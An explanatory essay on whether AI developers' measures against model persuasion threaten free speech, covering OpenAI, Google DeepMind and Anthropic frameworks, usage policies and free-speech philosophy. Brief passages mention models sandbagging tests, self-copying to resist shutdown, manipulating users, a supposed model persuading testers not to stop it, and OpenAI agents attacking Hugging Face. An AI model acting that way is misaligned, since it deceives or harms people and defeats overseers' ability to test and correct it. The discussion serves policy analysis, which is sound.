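# Free-speech and viewpoint-neutrality objections to AI developers policing persuasion

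## What have AI developers done about persuasion, and what is the objection?

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication, honest or not. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write op-eds, sales pitches and fundraising letters on request, and they can argue with one reader for as long as the reader wants. Since 2023, some of the companies that build these models have listed their ability to persuade as a possible catastrophic risk, alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The free-speech objection is that most persuasion is legitimate, so a company that guards against it ends up judging political speech.

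Rational persuasion means openly offering reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. A rule is viewpoint-neutral if it treats speech the same whichever side the speaker takes, and content-neutral if it treats speech the same whatever the subject. A ban on all campaign material is viewpoint-neutral because it applies equally to every party, but not content-neutral because it singles out politics.

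### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it requires once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published its first framework in September 2023. As the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic paired each capability level with the protections that level would need, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place before a model reached the next level. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if it fell well short of the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were working.

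For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the "High" threshold for biology at giving meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to holding back a model that reaches this threshold until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The company has to agree on what the bad outcome is and have a test that detects the ability to cause it, but it doesn't have to predict when a model will gain that ability.

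### OpenAI's persuasion scale of 2023

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023. The framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. OpenAI's reasoning about persuasion was largely based on cost. Strong persuasion is normally scarce because it takes a lot of human effort, such as holding a one-to-one conversation for a grassroots campaign or making a highly polished podcast. A model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill for almost nothing, so OpenAI graded models by the quality of human persuasion they could match at that cost.

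| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact | Release allowed |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as typical human writing or talk, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet | A significant aid to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, scams and targeted phishing | Release allowed |
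| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes | No release, but development may continue |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No release and no further development |

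The consequences depended on a model's score after OpenAI added its protections, so a model that scored "High" without them could still be released if they lowered its score to "Medium". OpenAI called the levels speculative and expected to refine them. It also put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets) under the same heading.

The rationale for the "Medium" level lists get-out-the-vote campaigns alongside scams and phishing because the scale measures how well content works, not whether it is honest. The same is true of the "High" level. A country-wide change agent could be a demagogue or the leader of a suffrage movement, and a model as persuasive as either would have received the same score and been barred from release. Only the "Critical" level refers to the listener's interest, and applying it requires someone to decide what a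 stranger's natural interest is.

### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI dropped the category on 15 April 2025. In the second version of its framework it tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To earn a place, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
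- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: there is a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm.
- *Net new*: the outcome was not achievable at that scale, by that actor or for that cost with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm strikes at once, or becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

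OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It says the risks in its persuasion category "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

OpenAI did not assess persuasion against each of the five criteria in turn, though the sentence stating its conclusion relies on the definition of severe harm. That definition counts deaths, injuries and dollars, and a swung election may not involve enough of any of them to qualify, however much it matters. Changes of opinion also tend to be slow, and people can change their minds back. Whether the harm is "net new" is harder to judge than it looks. Propaganda is old, but the criterion mentions cost, and cost was OpenAI's own reason in 2023 for thinking that models changed anything.

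OpenAI did not move persuasion to its second tier either. That tier, called "research categories", covers dangers that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve more study, such as a model's ability to deliberately underperform on tests or to copy itself and resist shutdown. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, says OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on C2PA, an industry effort to label where digital content comes from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

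Some critics were suspicious of when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "Medium" on persuasion, the last level at which the 2023 rules allowed release. In Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worried about companies that demote a risk just as their systems begin to approach it. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it. The same revision also let OpenAI release a model rated "High" in any tracked category if it had adequate safeguards, so keeping persuasion on the list would have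 restricted the company less than the old rules suggest.

Other critics cared more that persuasion was missing from the framework than why OpenAI had removed it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that much of the answer to AI persuasion has to come from society, but denies that this excuses OpenAI. It argues that such frameworks need to include persuasion, and objects that OpenAI no longer lists it even as a research category. By contrast, an anonymous AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. He thought the risk was hard to test before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than the risk of AI helping with a chemical attack or a hack.

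The closest anyone in that article came to discussing free speech was the word "ambivalent". OpenAI's published reasons for the removal concern the size and kind of harm and where it should be dealt with, and they do not mention free expression, political neutrality or the legitimacy of advocacy. The free-speech objection is therefore a separate argument that happens to support part of what OpenAI did, and the removal does not prove that OpenAI accepts it.

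### Google DeepMind adds a threshold and Anthropic has none

Five months later Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went the other way. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a new threshold for "harmful manipulation", the name that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also uses. The wording in version 3.1, which came out on 17 April 2026 as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has several parts, and a model has to satisfy all of them:

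- It has manipulative capabilities.
- They are strong enough to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially".
- The change happens over the course of interactions with the model, in "identified high stakes contexts".
- The reasonable result is additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Google's threshold is narrower than OpenAI's 2023 scale. A model that wrote brilliant and honest campaign speeches would have rated higher on OpenAI's scale, but it should not reach Google's threshold, provided that Google can tell manipulative capabilities from persuasive ones and harmful changes of belief from harmless ones. Those distinctions matter because, without the words "manipulative" and "harm", Google's wording would also describe an excellent public-health campaign.

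Google calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory", says research on manipulation as a severe risk is nascent, and warns that it may change the threshold substantially. It also argues against measures to protect the model from theft that would substantially hinder innovation, because harm from manipulation would build up slowly and society has defences of its own. It still recommends the same level of security as for its biological and cyber thresholds.

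Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in key fields. (A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend.) The policy treats manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to its own users, and Anthropic wants developers to show evidence that their models lack this tendency. This concern is about the model's own conduct, so it does not cover a campaigner who asks Claude for a forceful leaflet. Anthropic leaves concerns short of catastrophe to its usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do, and to its research on social effects. Anthropic (2026) summarises past revisions on its website, from October 2024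 to May 2026, and none of the changes listed concerns persuasion, so this does not look like a retreat of the kind OpenAI made.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU and again covers harmful manipulation. It describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes influence operations, election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but it sets out none for manipulation and so has no manipulation threshold that could delay a launch. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing beforehand.

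OpenAI is revising the older framework. Constantin (2026) reported the plan in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August, a month after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Persuasion does not seem to be the reason for the revision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI tied its new safeguards to that attack and to the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but still directed readers to the framework of April 2025.

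### The objection, and what it applies to

The objection begins with the premise that most attempts to change minds are legitimate. Campaigners, advertisers, preachers and newspaper columnists make them every day without asking permission. A company that treats its model's persuasive power as a danger has to decide which attempts are dangerous, and on a contested question it can hardly do so without a view about which side is right. Since a great many people now write and argue using tools from a few companies, those companies' views would tilt public debate, whether or not anyone intended it. On this view, developers should leave persuasion alone, or act only against wrongs they can identify without judging the opinion.

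The objection becomes more pressing if the models are strong persuaders, because the company then controls something more valuable. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A scale that measures only persuasive effect would place that result towards the dangerous end.

How much force the objection has depends on what a developer does, and "policing persuasion" is a loose phrase for four different activities.

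Measuring a model's persuasiveness means running tests, such as having it argue with volunteers and recording how far their opinions move. These tests don't restrict anyone's speech. Any objection a sceptic might have to the choice of topics would be about research design.

Delaying a release is more serious because it holds back speech by denying people a tool they could have used to make their case. But a delay hardly favors any viewpoint, since it affects people whatever their case is and doesn't require the company to read their messages. It may still be a bad idea for other reasons.

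The objection applies most strongly to refusals. Suppose one user asks for a leaflet against a new immigration law and another asks for a leaflet in favour. The model, or a filter on top of it, has to classify each request as advocacy or manipulation from the text it is given. It does this before the leaflet exists, and copies of the same model apply the same classification for everyone else who asks. If training has made the model slightly quicker to classify one side's arguments as manipulation, the bias recurs in every such conversation, and no single user can notice it.

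AI developers also monitor and ban users. A ban is harsher on the user than a refusal, but investigators can often base it on conduct, such as running a network of fake accounts or concealing who pays them, without judging the message. The objection applies when they base the ban on the message itself.

Given this list, OpenAI's decision of April 2025 looks rather strange. The company stopped testing for persuasion before release and dropped the rule that could have delayed a launch, the two activities that defenders of free speech have least reason to object to. It kept its instructions to the model, its restrictions on political customers and its investigations of users. Google's threshold starts with measurement, at the harmless end of the list, but if a model reached it, Google would begin a process whose possible safeguards include further safety training, monitoring, user verification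 and action against accounts. Google may choose the specific measures only then, so it is unclear whether its policy would ever lead it to judge someone's leaflet.

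## Why might persuasion be a different kind of risk from help with a bioweapon?

Laid out step by step, the free-speech objection looks like this:

1. Most persuasion is legitimate.
2. When persuasion leads to harm, the harm passes through the listener's own judgement.
3. People disagree about which changes of belief are harmful.
4. Anyone who dislikes a message can answer it.
5. So a company that restricts persuasion because of its effects has to take sides.

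Help with a bioweapon seems to differ from persuasion at almost every step. A working recipe for a pathogen is dangerous whatever its victims believe, hardly anyone disputes that an epidemic would be a harm, and a rebuttal can't stop a virus. If those differences hold up, a developer could be justified in refusing to explain how to grow anthrax without being entitled to refuse to write a persuasive leaflet. Some of the differences hold up better than others, and the point about legitimacy, which usually comes first, adds the least to the argument.

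### Most persuasion is legitimate

This is true, but it is just as true of biology and computer security. OpenAI introduces its biological category by mentioning discoveries and cures, and its cybersecurity category by mentioning the protection of vulnerable systems, but it still sets thresholds for both. Persuasion can likewise be almost entirely harmless and still include something worth guarding against.

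A defender of the objection might answer that harmful requests are so rare in politics that any filter will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose people send a model 10 million requests for political writing, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful by a definition that everyone accepts for the moment. Suppose also that a seemingly good detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

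| | Harmful requests | Innocent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 99,990 |
| Let through | 50 | 9,899,010 |

The detector flags about 105 innocent requests for each harmful one, so more than 99 in 100 flagged requests are innocent. If a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the detector catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, it flags *f*(1 − *p*) / (*cp*) innocent requests for each harmful one it catches. Raising the catch rate barely helps, because a detector that caught every harmful request would still flag 100 innocent ones for each. To reach a one-to-one ratio, the developer would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

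The same formula applies to subjects other than politics. If the political requests were replaced with 10 million questions about biology and the other numbers stayed the same, the detector would flag 105 students and researchers for every would-be poisoner. Anyone who rejects the political filter because of this ratio alone must also reject the biology filter, so the rarity of harmful requests doesn't distinguish the two cases.

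Persuasion might differ from help with a bioweapon in how much harm each kind of mistake does. The detector is worth running if it prevents more harm than it causes. On these numbers, that means missing a harmful request must do, on average, more than 105 times as much harm as flagging an innocent one. Help with a bioweapon easily meets that condition. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 of the harmful requests would ever lead to an attack, that a refusal would stop it, and that each attack would kill 1,000 people. The 950 catches would then save 95 lives on average, with about 1,050 requests wrongly flagged for each life saved. A biologist who has to rephrase her question or prove where she works may lose an afternoon. Most people would accept that trade, and OpenAI is concerned about worse attacks than this.

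Both numbers are much harder to estimate in politics. One missed leaflet seldom changes anything, though a thousand fake letters to a legislature might. A false flag denies a citizen some help with making her case, perhaps in the week before a vote, and one side of a dispute may be flagged more often than the other. If each side sends half of the innocent requests, the detector might wrongly flag 0.5% of one side's and 1.5% of the other's. The overall rate would still be 1% and every figure in the table would stay the same, but one side would have about 25,000 requests flagged and the other about 75,000. A biology filter can also be unfair, for example to researchers without a university address, but it doesn't favor one side in an election.

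Another problem with the 95% figure is that someone must already have sorted the requests correctly to calculate it. In biology, a developer can ask specialists whether each answer in a sample would help a novice make a known agent. They will disagree about borderline cases, such as how much a published paper gives away, but those are disagreements about fact. If the developer gave a panel of political scientists 1,000 leaflets and asked which were harmful, the answers would partly depend on the panel's politics, so the 95% would measure how well the detector agrees with the panel.

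This also weakens the usual remedy for false flags, a second check. If two detectors with the same error rates made their mistakes independently, applying the second only to requests flagged by the first would leave about 1,000 innocent requests flagged alongside 903 harmful ones, a huge improvement. But if both have learned to flag one side's arguments, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

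### The listener's judgement stands between the message and the harm

The best-known philosophical argument for treating persuasion differently comes from Thomas Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), which distinguishes two ways speech can lead to harmful acts. A speaker can point out what the listener takes to be good reasons for acting, or give her the means to do something she already wanted to do. Scanlon thought that a state may ban a recipe for nerve gas because it supplies means, but may not ban a pamphlet that argues for breaking an unjust law merely because readers might agree with its reasons.

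MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* sets out the two parts of what Scanlon called the Millian Principle. A state may not justify a legal restriction on speech by citing the harm people suffer in coming to believe something false, or the harm done by people who act because the speech convinced them that the act was worth performing. The principle rules out only these justifications, so a state could still restrict the same speech for another reason, such as sharing out access to broadcasting fairly. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* accordingly treats the principle as a constraint on what the state may do rather than a right to speak.

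Scanlon based the principle on the idea that a legitimate state has only the powers that citizens could recognise while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such a citizen has to see herself as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. She can't consistently let the state decide which arguments are too dangerous for her to hear, because she would then be relying on its judgement instead of her own.

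The principle is named after John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) contains the classic defence of free discussion. Mill made an exception for speech that amounts to "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". His example was the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. A newspaper may print it, but the state may punish someone who delivers the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. One plausible reading is that the mob has no time or calm to think about what it hears, so the speech can lead to violence without the listeners first judging it for themselves.

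Applied to chatbots, Scanlon's distinction puts most help with weapons on one side and most political argument on the other, as the objection requires. But some acts fall on both sides. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone tells a bank robber that a certain bank has poor security. He has given her a reason to choose that bank and some of the means to rob it. Similarly, a model that writes a leaflet gives the campaigner a means of persuasion and, through the campaigner, gives readers reasons. The same is true when a model writes an email for a fraudster to trick pensioners out of their savings, except that the reasons are false. A developer can refuse the fraudster without doubting that pensioners are capable of judgement.

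A person's judgement also intervenes in the bioweapon case, since somebody with a pathogen recipe still has to decide to release the pathogen. That person already wants to do it but lacks the ability, whereas persuasion can create the desire. In either case, the victims may be people who never took part in the conversation. Scanlon's principle puts responsibility on the person who weighed the reasons and acted, which is a sensible way to allocate blame. But a safety framework is meant to prevent deaths, and for that purpose it may not matter much who would be to blame.

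Scanlon later gave up part of the theory. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he called his appeal to autonomy a mistake and "implausibly broad". He complained that people use the word for a capacity, for a kind of liberty and for responsibility for one's own beliefs, which play different roles in an argument. He now begins with three sets of interests. Speakers have an interest in reaching others, audiences in hearing information and opinion, and everyone else in living in a society with healthy politics and a lively culture. He judges a proposed restriction by asking whether the power to impose it would threaten those interests.

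On this approach, governments may not restrict political speech on the ground that it will give citizens false beliefs, because citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds and a government with that power would clearly threaten it. But free speech is no objection to laws against false advertising if they don't threaten anyone's ability to decide, and perhaps improve it. Scanlon still accepts his old principle within public discourse, by which he means discussion of how people are to govern themselves.

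The later theory strengthens the objection in politics and weakens it elsewhere. A company that refuses to write a fraudulent investment pitch doesn't threaten anyone's ability to decide for themselves, but one that refuses to write arguments about immigration might, especially if people have few other tools or its refusals lean one way. The company couldn't solve the problem by exempting only elections. Scanlon's example is a law against the film *Brokeback Mountain* for showing homosexuality in a favourable light. He argues that such a law would be wrong even apart from any effect on legislation, because people also have an interest in shaping social attitudes and deciding how to live.

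Audiences also have an interest in being well placed to think, which Scanlon notes can include freedom from noise and cacophony. This interest may conflict with speakers' interest in access to an audience. If machine-written comments flooded a public consultation, limiting their number might help readers make up their minds, even though it would restrict what some people could send. Developers therefore have a respectable reason to limit volume, and they can do so without considering the opinions in the comments.

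### Strauss's exception for lies

In *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991), the legal scholar David Strauss proposed a similar rule, which he called the persuasion principle. If speech causes harm by persuading people, the government may not count that harm as any part of its justification for restricting the speech. Strauss thought this explained most of American free-speech law. Like the early Scanlon, he based the principle on respect for people's autonomy, so it doesn't depend on good arguments defeating bad ones.

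The same foundation gave Strauss a reason to exclude lies. Varat (2006) explains in *Deception and the First Amendment* that Strauss compared the manipulative liar to a government that suppresses speech because of its persuasive effect. Both impose a kind of "mental slavery". The liar interferes with the victim's control over her own reasoning and makes it serve "the liar's ends, not the victim's own". On this account, bans on lying and on censorship both protect people's control over their own reasoning.

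Someone can therefore accept the persuasion principle completely and still want AI models to refuse manipulation. A developer that restricted only manipulation would be protecting the listener's judgement, which is the basis of the objection. The objection would then have to be that the company can't reliably recognise manipulation, or that its staff will end up using the word for arguments they dislike.

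Varat gives some reason to worry about this even with plain lies, where the concept seems clearest. He thinks a regime that tolerated no deception would make people afraid to speak, particularly when they might anger those who enforce it. He also notes that American courts have struck down bans on telling fortunes for money unless the bans covered only people who knew that what they said was false or that they lacked the powers they claimed. Varat thinks even these narrow bans are risky, because a court asking whether a fortune-teller sincerely believes in her powers can easily end up judging whether the belief has merit.

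A developer has less evidence than a court about whether someone is lying. If a user requests a leaflet claiming that a new tax will close village shops, the developer can't question her about what she believes. If it decides that she must be lying because the claim is implausible, it is relying on its own judgment of the claim.

### People disagree about which changes of belief are harmful

Mill's main argument against censorship, which an essay on The Victorian Web calls the "Avoidance of Mistake Argument", is that people are fallible, so those who suppress an opinion may suppress a true one. People who fear punishment also trim their views to fit the orthodoxy, and new truths stop appearing. Mill also thought that a suppressed opinion might contain part of the truth, and that even a true belief becomes empty words if nobody has to defend it.

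One reply is that everyone acts on fallible beliefs, so the possibility of a mistake hardly proves that a government should do nothing about an opinion it has good grounds to think false and dangerous. Mill answered that people may rely on an opinion in practice only because others have been free to contradict it and have failed to refute it, so a government that silences the critics of an opinion loses its grounds for relying on it.

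That answer points to a real difference between biology and politics. When a company refuses to give out a method for making nerve gas, chemists can still dispute every claim in the textbook, and the company has as much reason as before to believe the method is dangerous. But if it refuses to help anyone argue that, for example, a vaccination programme is a mistake, it makes criticism of the programme slightly harder to produce, and the absence of good criticism was part of the reason to trust the programme. One company's refusal has little effect as long as people can write their own arguments or use another model. The effect is larger if the main developers all train their models to refuse the same things.

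Mill's case for free speech has gaps. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that it depends on factual claims about when suppression hides the truth, and gives the example of birtherism, the false theory that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. People probably learned nothing from hearing that theory repeated over and over. Because Mill's argument rests on the value of true beliefs, it also allows that other values, such as security, can outweigh free speech in a particular case.

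Supporters of safety frameworks instead reply that the frameworks' thresholds concern severe harm and leave ordinary advocacy alone. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation, for example, requires harm on a severe scale. The worse an outcome is, the fewer people dispute that it is bad. People who disagree about immigration can agree that a massacre is a disaster. A high threshold therefore removes much of the disagreement on which the objection relies. Strauss also allowed an exception to his own principle when following it would have too severe consequences.

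People can agree that an outcome would be terrible and still disagree about what causes it. Almost everybody would regard a civil war as a catastrophe, but they disagree about whose speeches make one more likely, and partisans usually suspect the other side's. With a weapon, scientists can study which steps a novice fails at and whether a model's instructions get him past them. A political message could lead to a severe outcome only through thousands of people's decisions and whatever else is happening in the country. A company that refused to help with the message because of that risk would have to make a political forecast, which would probably be controversial.

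### Others can answer back

In *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, a 1974 libel case, the US Supreme Court said that under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, there is "no such thing as a false idea". In the Court's view, correcting harmful opinions depends on competition from other ideas. Varat thinks the point is that people distrust the government to separate truth from falsehood for them, not that competition always does so.

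Answering back works as a practical safeguard only if opponents know about the message and have time to reply, and the listener can still weigh what they say. Political advertising on television meets these conditions fairly well, because a rival campaign can watch the advertisement and respond the next day. By contrast, no rival knows what a chatbot wrote in a long private conversation. The listener can still look for other views, but only if she thinks to do so. If a false message about polling hours goes out on the morning of the vote, a correction comes too late to help.

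The ability to respond is also not unique to speech. Companies repair the flaws that hackers use, and defenders can run the same models as attackers. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity as a catastrophic risk, because an attack may come faster than the repair. Biology has fewer such defences, so comparing persuasion with a bioweapon supports the objection more than comparing it with a cyberattack does.

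Zvi Mowshowitz makes the most radical challenge in the LessWrong essay criticising OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework. He charges that OpenAI left the risk out because it regards the danger as mundane and reversible, and he doesn't expect the danger to stay that way. He grants that it can be reasonable to exclude harms that society can repair after they start, but he worries that persuasion might prevent the repair, because a sufficiently persuasive model would have talked people out of stopping it.

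Mowshowitz applies this to OpenAI's old "Critical" level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model could presumably convince the people it talked to that it was not at that level, and it might convince other AI systems too. He suspects the trouble would begin well below "Critical". So he wants developers to track persuasion before it becomes dangerous, because testing might come too late once the model had persuaded the testers.

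If a system like that existed, the listener's judgement would no longer protect her, and neither would her access to other arguments, because she needs judgement to use them. The objection relies on both protections. Her position would resemble that of Mill's angry mob, even if she were sitting calmly at home. A pandemic, however dreadful, leaves doctors able to recognise it, whereas such a system could leave people unable to recognise the harm it was doing.

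However, the argument relies on a large assumption that a model able to persuade more people than any human could would also leave people unable to judge for themselves. A model might outdo every human debater because it knows more and explains it better, in which case its listeners could check the evidence and would often be right to change their minds. Experiments can measure how far opinions move, but that alone doesn't show whether the listeners were reasoning. Rival models might also restore some of the competition that Mowshowitz expects to disappear, though a person who can't resist either of two models isn't obviously exercising judgement.

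Even if Mowshowitz is right, his argument supports testing models early and holding back the dangerous ones, and neither measure favours a political party. It gives a company no reason to stop a model of ordinary ability from writing a leaflet.

### Does a company have to take sides?

The premise that people disagree about harm supports the objection's conclusion most directly. The other premises explain why taking sides matters and why the company might do better to leave the messages alone.

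Scanlon's and Strauss's principles are about governments, so a critic of AI developers needs an argument that applies to private companies. Strauss conceded that his principle has a libertarian bias because it addresses wrongs by government but gives too little weight to comparable wrongs by private parties. His concession suggests that an AI developer might wrong people by controlling what they can argue, and also by selling a model that manipulates them.

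Huemer (2022), in *When to Suppress Speech*, argues that private parties have good reason to suppress lies about objective facts and personal attacks on people who are not public figures, but should not suppress offensive or wrongheaded opinions on matters of public interest. He warns that those who suppress opinions may entrench their own errors, deepen distrust and polarisation, and frighten people away from related subjects that nobody meant to restrict. This position doesn't require users to be perfectly rational, and Huemer admits that debate doesn't guarantee that the truth will win.

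Distrust of whoever regulates speech may be another reason to treat persuasion differently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* describes a family of theories that protect speech because governments can't be trusted to regulate it. The same reasoning applies to a company with commercial interests, employees who may lean one way politically, and officials it would like to please. People might distrust the company about biology too, but an outside biologist can examine its refusal to provide a laboratory protocol and show that it made a mistake. When the company refuses to provide a political argument it considers harmful, the two sides may not share a standard that an outsider could use to correct it.

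However, a company can restrict persuasion without taking sides if it ignores the expected effect on opinion and looks instead for things like a false statement about when the polls close, a forged signature or a thousand invented authors. A wrong polling date is wrong whichever party it helps. The company could also refuse all campaign material, but it would then refuse a great deal of legitimate speech. Neutrality is harder with claims that are neither plainly false nor plainly honest. For example, a leaflet warning that a bill will ruin the health service is making a prediction, and a company can hardly call the warning manipulative without forming a view about the bill.

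## What political uses do developers forbid, and why object if they are private companies?

Among the largest AI developers, OpenAI comes closest to refusing all campaign material. The version of its *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 forbids customers to use its services for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". (Demobilization means discouraging people from voting.) Anthropic had a similar ban but narrowed it in 2025. How serious a free-speech problem such rules create depends on how much ordinary political speech they forbid, and on whether a private company's refusal can be a free-speech problem at all.

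### What the rules cover

OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines "campaigning" more narrowly than most people would, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT for internal memos, research and data analysis, and to draft a speech or slogan that a person will deliver. OpenAI forbids using it to create campaign emails, texts, posts or personalised advertisements, to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. It also forbids using it to write different messages for different groups of voters, even if a human reviews each one. These limits apply to private citizens as well as official campaigns.

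OpenAI says it wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Before the 2024 elections, it said more specifically that it was still trying to find out how effective its tools were at personalised persuasion, and that it would not let people build applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more. The ban therefore addressed much the same worry as the persuasion category in OpenAI's safety framework.

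OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) adds a rule for the model itself against helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views". OpenAI places the rule at "root" level, so no customer or user can switch it off. ChatGPT should write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the audience is broad. But it should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or one aimed at 32-year-old Black men to convince them to support abortion bans.

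The first letter is manipulative by almost any definition, but the second might be honest, since the request mentions only an audience and a conclusion. OpenAI seems to be using a narrow audience as a proxy for manipulation. The model can usually recognise a named audience without judging the opinion, but this approach also turns away people who only want to explain how a policy would affect a particular group.

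The rule applies even when the listener asks to be persuaded. In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two says he may vote for Candidate X and asks ChatGPT to change his mind. ChatGPT should give him relevant information and the general case for Candidate Y, but no argument tailored to him. OpenAI's reason is that people could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. That is a sensible concern about enforcement, but it means a man who wants the best argument against his own view gets a weaker one because other people might lie.

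Anthropic's old policy covered more than OpenAI's current definition of campaigning does. Anthropic barred customers from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, and its ban on lobbying covered efforts to sway public opinion on specific legislation. In its *Usage policy update* (15 August 2025), Anthropic explained that it had thought a blanket ban appropriate because the risks AI-generated content posed to democratic processes were unknown. Users had since complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Since 15 September 2025, the company has prohibited political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or involve "voter and campaign targeting".

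The table compares these rules with those of Google, Meta and xAI. The entries for those three companies rely on *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026), a comparison from 10 June that draws mainly on the companies' election statements. "None reported" means that Bernard mentions no such rule for the company's AI models, though its general terms may contain one.

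| Company | Campaigning | Lobbying | Voter targeting | Election interference and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (policy effective November 2026) | Bans scaled messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure | Bans it | Bans messages for separate groups and choosing who receives which | Bans both |
| Anthropic (rules effective September 2025, election statement April 2026) | Bans deceptive campaigns but allows other campaign content | Ended its blanket ban in 2025 | Bans it | Bans voter fraud, interference with voting systems, misleading voting information and fake political content |
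| Google (June 2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported | Has rules against deception in search, advertising and YouTube |
| Meta (June 2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported | Has general rules against electoral interference, and bans creating or promoting disinformation with its Llama models |
| xAI (June 2026) | No clear election policies | No clear election policies | No clear election policies | No clear election policies |

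The 2026 US midterm elections did little to change the two companies' basic positions. In an update of 20 October to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI kept its ban on campaign messaging at scale and said it would still accept no political advertisements on its platform. It also began to answer requests for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, with cartoons, so that viewers would be less likely to mistake them for photographs. OpenAI says this leaves room for social commentary, but satirists may want more realistic images than it will now produce.

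*An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, counting requests to create campaign content as legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. Anthropic sorted the requests itself, so the scores measure how reliably the models follow its classification. They give little reassurance to people who would classify the requests differently.

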